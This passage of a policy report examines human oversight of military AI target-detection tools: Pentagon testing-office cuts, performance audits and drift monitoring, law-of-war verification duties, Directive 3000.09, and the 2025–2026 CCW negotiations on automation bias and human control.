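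The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and staff decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on GAO's breakdown, the load rose from about three programmes per post to nearly six, then fell to about four if the list stayed the same length. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Two years earlier, the office had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more fast-track programmes.

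GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff had to oversee programmes in unfamiliar fields, and they lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Those staff had an interest in defending their office, and GAO did not measure how many faults had gone undetected, but the lost posts and the interrupted access are documented.

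Former officials were divided over the cut. Some told Defense One (2025), in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, that it might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety, since the services would still run their own tests. Others, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, thought it could speed up fielding but sacrifice independent oversight. Independence is particularly valuable when testing operators with a detector, because the results can embarrass both the company that built the detector and the command that trained the operators.

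In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which she and other members of Congress asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires him to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. They also objected that DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defends the staff cuts as saving money. Removing existing reports saves very little and takes away one of the few places where outsiders could read how weapons had performed in tests.

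The Pentagon's digital and AI office also has too few people to check AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a division there whose job includes rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The unit that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, and its January strategy had put speed first. Since March, the digital and AI office has also overseen the Maven Smart System, so it is responsible both for expanding the platform and for much of the checking.

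### Monitoring in service

Even a thorough test covers only the model, users and conditions it included. The Department of Defense guidebook warns of *performance drift*, in which results in the field diverge from test results because the surroundings or the software have changed. It recommends measuring performance continuously and agreeing in advance on thresholds that trigger intervention.

As a first step in monitoring, the software should log the image, model version, label and score for each detection, along with the analyst's decision, how long she took and which other images she opened. CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and that a designated officer record both system flaws and user mistakes.

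The *override rate*, the share of labels that analysts reject, is easy to calculate from the log but hard to interpret. If it falls from 12 to 4 percent, the detector may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking. If analysts also began spending less time on each image, that would suggest they had stopped checking, but only an audit can determine which explanation is correct.

In an audit, someone who has not seen the original decision re-examines a random sample, preferably with later or better imagery. Suppose 67 percent of the launcher alerts that a cell keeps are normally correct. A weekly audit of 100 kept alerts will then find about 67 correct ones, with some chance variation. If the cell investigates whenever the number is 57 or lower, it will investigate about once a year when nothing has changed. If snow reduces the true figure to 45 percent, the first audit will almost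 certainly reveal it. A drop to 60 percent has only about a 30 percent chance of triggering an investigation each week, so it may take several weeks to detect.

Missed targets are much harder to audit. In the earlier example, the detector left 9,712 vehicles unflagged, ten of which were launchers. A random sample of 300 of them would contain no launchers nearly three-quarters of the time. Auditors can improve their chances by checking mainly vehicles that scored just below the threshold, but they also need to check some low-scoring ones, because a detector in unfamiliar terrain may give a launcher a score close to zero.

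Software can warn earlier by checking whether incoming images differ from the training data, without needing to know which labels are right. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to make it possible to detect such changes in time. It also requires each programme to define in advance what will trigger a new test.

Every model update should also trigger a retest. Maven's developers have worked in 90-day cycles, and no force could repeat 15,000 human trials every three months. Instead, a force can automatically run the new model on the held-out images and then show analysts mainly the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If the update changes 400 labels out of 10,000, the analysts can review all 400 in under five hours at 40 seconds each.

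A smaller three-arm test is still necessary after a major update, because analysts may change how they work even where the labels stay the same. If they have heard that the new version is better, they may search the unflagged images less carefully. The manual also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. If the unit does return to an earlier version, it should tell its analysts which one they are using.

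## Legal and policy rules on human oversight

The law of armed conflict obliges the people who plan attacks to check their targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty most fully. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it. However, the Red Cross regards its core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains similar duties.

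### The duties to distinguish, verify and stop

Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

A detector helps most with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and much less with objects that are military only because of how people use them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The label "bus" is correct throughout, but the bus is a lawful target for only part of that time.

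Under the rule of *precaution*, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. If they doubt whether a school or a home is in military use, the protocol requires them to presume that it isn't.

No treaty expresses doubt as a percentage. In the launcher example, 40 of the 121 vehicles that the careful reviewer kept are not launchers. Attacking all 121 would be hard to reconcile with a duty to verify each target.

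### "Feasible" when a newer image is minutes away

The 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers commonly apply the same definition to attacks in general. The definition doesn't require certainty, but skipping a check becomes harder to justify as the check becomes quicker and easier.

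Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to fetch the newest satellite image of a target and compare it with an older one. Checking 1,000 planned targets this way takes about 83 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for ten analysts. A staff with weeks to prepare can do that. If a launcher is about to fire on a city, five minutes may be too long, and a commander could lawfully act on the drone video already on the screen. If the archive has no newer image, getting one may mean waiting for a satellite or diverting a drone from another task.

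Commanders sometimes have good reason to rush even planned strikes, because surprise has military value on the first day of a war and they may not have enough analysts to check every target beforehand. But that argument is stronger for an air-defence radar, which could help shoot down the attacker's aircraft that night, than for a building that will still be there next week. If the strike on the building can wait, the commander can hold the order until someone has checked a new image of it.

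Commanders' legal responsibility depends on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained, not on what investigators find later. This standard gives less protection to a commander whose own archive held a newer picture than to one fooled by a good decoy. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify those targets. On that view, a headquarters whose software could have fetched an image automatically has a poor defence if it argues that nobody requested the image.

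### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

It is disputed whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare. A program that tracks fuel supplies surely isn't, but one that proposes people and buildings to attack affects who dies more than many weapons do. For that reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to conduct mandatory legal reviews of AI decision-support systems.

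A legal review would probably not ban a system that labels objects on a map, because such a map can be used lawfully. The review would be useful for the conditions it set. For example, lawyers could approve a detector for finding vehicles in the desert but require a second source in snow. To set these conditions, they would need results from tests of analysts working with the detector.

### Directive 3000.09

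The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's use of "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so a ship's crew defending against a salvo of missiles may switch on a weapon that fires by itself. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not.

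The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. A detector in an armoured vehicle's gunsight therefore seems to fall within the directive as part of a weapon. The same detector feeding a map in a headquarters is not clearly covered, because the map is not a weapon system, so a wrong "launcher" label could come under different rules in the vehicle and in the headquarters.

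Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. They blame this gap on a mistaken presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force. In their view, the software narrows the decision before the person sees it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the directive narrow. The law of armed conflict applies to a strike whatever software helped plan it, and the Pentagon has separate rules for testing AI. A weapons directive that covered all planning software would also bring in many harmless tools. But this supports drawing the line at software that nominates targets, which is roughly what the critics propose. They would amend the directive to require a named accountable person for each engagement, operator review of each AI-generated target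 at every stage, and preserved logs that people can read. Their demand that operators review targets "carefully" is weak because "carefully" is no easier to check than "appropriate".

The directive's terms and coverage were still in dispute in 2026. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions because people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress had earlier required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, which gives legislators notice but sets no standard for reviewing targets. Also in July, senators were moving to restrict how the department develops and uses AI, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found that important gaps remained in civilian protection.

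### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

The declaration says that states should train personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training those who approve its use is helpful because a commander may see only the end of a process that began with a detector. But the clause relies on training to reduce automation bias, and the experiments on training found only partial benefits. A state could also train its analysts well and still give them too little time to apply what they learned.

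The declaration also says that the relevant defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data sources, design procedures and documentation. An auditor could learn from these that a model was trained mostly on desert images, but not whether an analyst opened the image of the target before approving a strike.

### Automation bias in the Geneva negotiations

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of governmental experts has met under it in Geneva for years to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

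The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 negotiating draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), says that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other clauses call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", understandable interfaces, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The automation-bias clause doesn't specify any measures or how a state would show that they had worked. An earlier draft used the words "detect, correct or mitigate" about bias, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Keeping "detect" would have implied that someone had to measure bias.

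Delegates argued over how firm the text should be. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for a binding treaty and objected to wording that separated these measures from states' legal obligations. In the last week of talks, Ukraine asked to replace "should" with "must" in the bias clauses, arguing that precautions in attack are a duty, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Peru suggested replacing "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible" in one of these clauses, which would have brought it closer to the existing law on precautions.

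The wording on human control also shifted. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the final day, however, Türkiye referred to the text's phrase as "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. It added that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia later told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

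The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A targeting platform that only proposes strikes to a person seems to fall outside this description.

The boundary is not entirely clear. Before the text was adopted, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or main function. A remotely operated weapon that could fire by itself after a change of settings might therefore qualify, even if the army always has a gunner fire it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted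 text only requires them to operate together. Read literally, this could include a sensor network or analysis program that sometimes supplies data to an autonomous weapon, and which might then need an Article 36 review. The chair held that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari says it is unclear whether states intended the wider result.

The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open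 to one. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

Even a strong treaty might do little for an analyst approving boxes on a map, because its clause on automation bias would apply only to autonomous weapons. Automation bias is at least as serious in systems that depend on a person's approval.

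### What a person's approval is worth

People who think that existing rules are sufficient argue roughly as follows:

1. Only people and states can have legal duties. Nobody can put software on trial.
2. A person who could refuse a strike and approves it has made the decision, whatever tools supplied the information.
3. If that person had too little time or faulty records, the fault lies with the commanders and procedures responsible, and existing law already covers them.

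They conclude that human approval preserves responsibility and that decision-support software needs no special rule.

Commanders have always relied on work they could not personally check. A general who approved a target in 1991 relied on specialists to interpret the photographs, and they probably did it better than he would have. If approval counted only when the approver had examined all the evidence, no large headquarters could function. A special rule for AI might also let officers blame the software for their own decisions.

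Their opponents accept that machines cannot bear responsibility. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS says the same. They dispute the claim that anyone who approves a strike has really decided on it, and argue instead:

1. Human approval is worth requiring because it can stop an unlawful strike.
2. It can do that only if the approver refuses unlawful targets more often than lawful ones.
3. To tell them apart, the approver needs time to look and information that could reveal a mistake. To act on the difference, the approver needs the authority to refuse.

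They conclude that an approval without these conditions is not oversight, even if a person gave it.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 targets, 20 of which are unlawful. One never opens the files and refuses 2 percent at random, which on average stops fewer than one of the 20 unlawful strikes. The other opens the files and refuses 60 percent of the unlawful targets and 2 percent of the lawful ones, which stops 12. Both officers sign every strike they approve, but only the second officer's signature is evidence that the target is lawful.

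When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. An analyst who cannot see the evidence or stop the strike is poorly placed to carry out that duty, but may still take the blame afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

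Defenders of the existing rules have good reasons for counting an approval even when the person who gave it lacked time or information. Both come in degrees, and a gunner with three seconds will never have enough of either. If lacking them invalidated an approval, an officer could escape blame by proving that he had never opened the file. Opponents can still blame the officer for signing without looking, while giving his signature no weight as evidence that anyone checked the target.

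The claim that existing law can hold the commanders responsible is harder to defend. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign held that the aircrew were not responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. Some accountability followed later, when the United States paid compensation and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. However, requiring a signature at every stage had not prevented the deaths.

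The opponents have the better argument about what an approval proves. The defenders are right that many errors are due to commanders and procedures, but this is a reason to regulate the procedures. Unless a rule limits how old an image may be or how fast a cell may work, it is hard to show that a commander chose the wrong pace.

### Rules that an inspector could check

An inspector can tell from a log whether an analyst opened a particular image before approving a target, but not whether human judgement was "appropriate". The table sets out what a checkable rule would have to specify and how close existing rules come.

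| Requirement | What an inspector could examine | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each kind of target | When the analyst opened the file and decided | Directive 3000.09 requires room for "appropriate" judgement but sets no time |
| Access to the source image | Whether the analyst opened it | The GGE on LAWS draft asks for understandable interfaces, for autonomous weapons only |
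| Maximum age of the data | When the sensor took the newest image | Additional Protocol I requires feasible verification but sets no age limit |
| Record of refusals | Number, reasons and what happened next | None of the rules described here requires one |
| Authority to refuse | Written orders, and cases where someone overruled a refusal | Additional Protocol I requires people to cancel unlawful attacks |
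| A named person for each target | The name in the log | Britain's JSP 936 names officers responsible for AI, but not for each target |
| New review after a software change | Model version and date of the last review | The GGE on LAWS draft covers significant changes to autonomous weapons |

The existing rules mostly state the right aim but leave each force to set measurable requirements. Some forces may set stricter limits in classified procedures. These could work well, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

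Setting the same minimum review time for every target would be a mistake, because ten minutes is impossible for a gunner and may be far too little for a building near a school. A workable rule could apply only to buildings on a planned target list. It might require an analyst who did not nominate the target to compare an image less than 72 hours old (an invented figure) with an older one. If the log preserved every refusal and override, an inspector could check compliance in a few minutes.

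An inspector could check the gunner's training records and the detector's test results from before the mission. A rule against firing on the detector's label alone would be much harder to enforce, because it might be impossible to establish what the gunner had relied on, even with video of the engagement and an interview.

People can satisfy any of these rules without thinking. An analyst can leave a file open for ten minutes while working on something else, and a unit that must report refusals can refuse a few easy cases to make its record look good. In the two-officer example, the officer who refused at random turned down 20 targets and the careful officer turned down about 32. Those totals are fairly similar, so only an audit of their decisions would show which officer had been checking.
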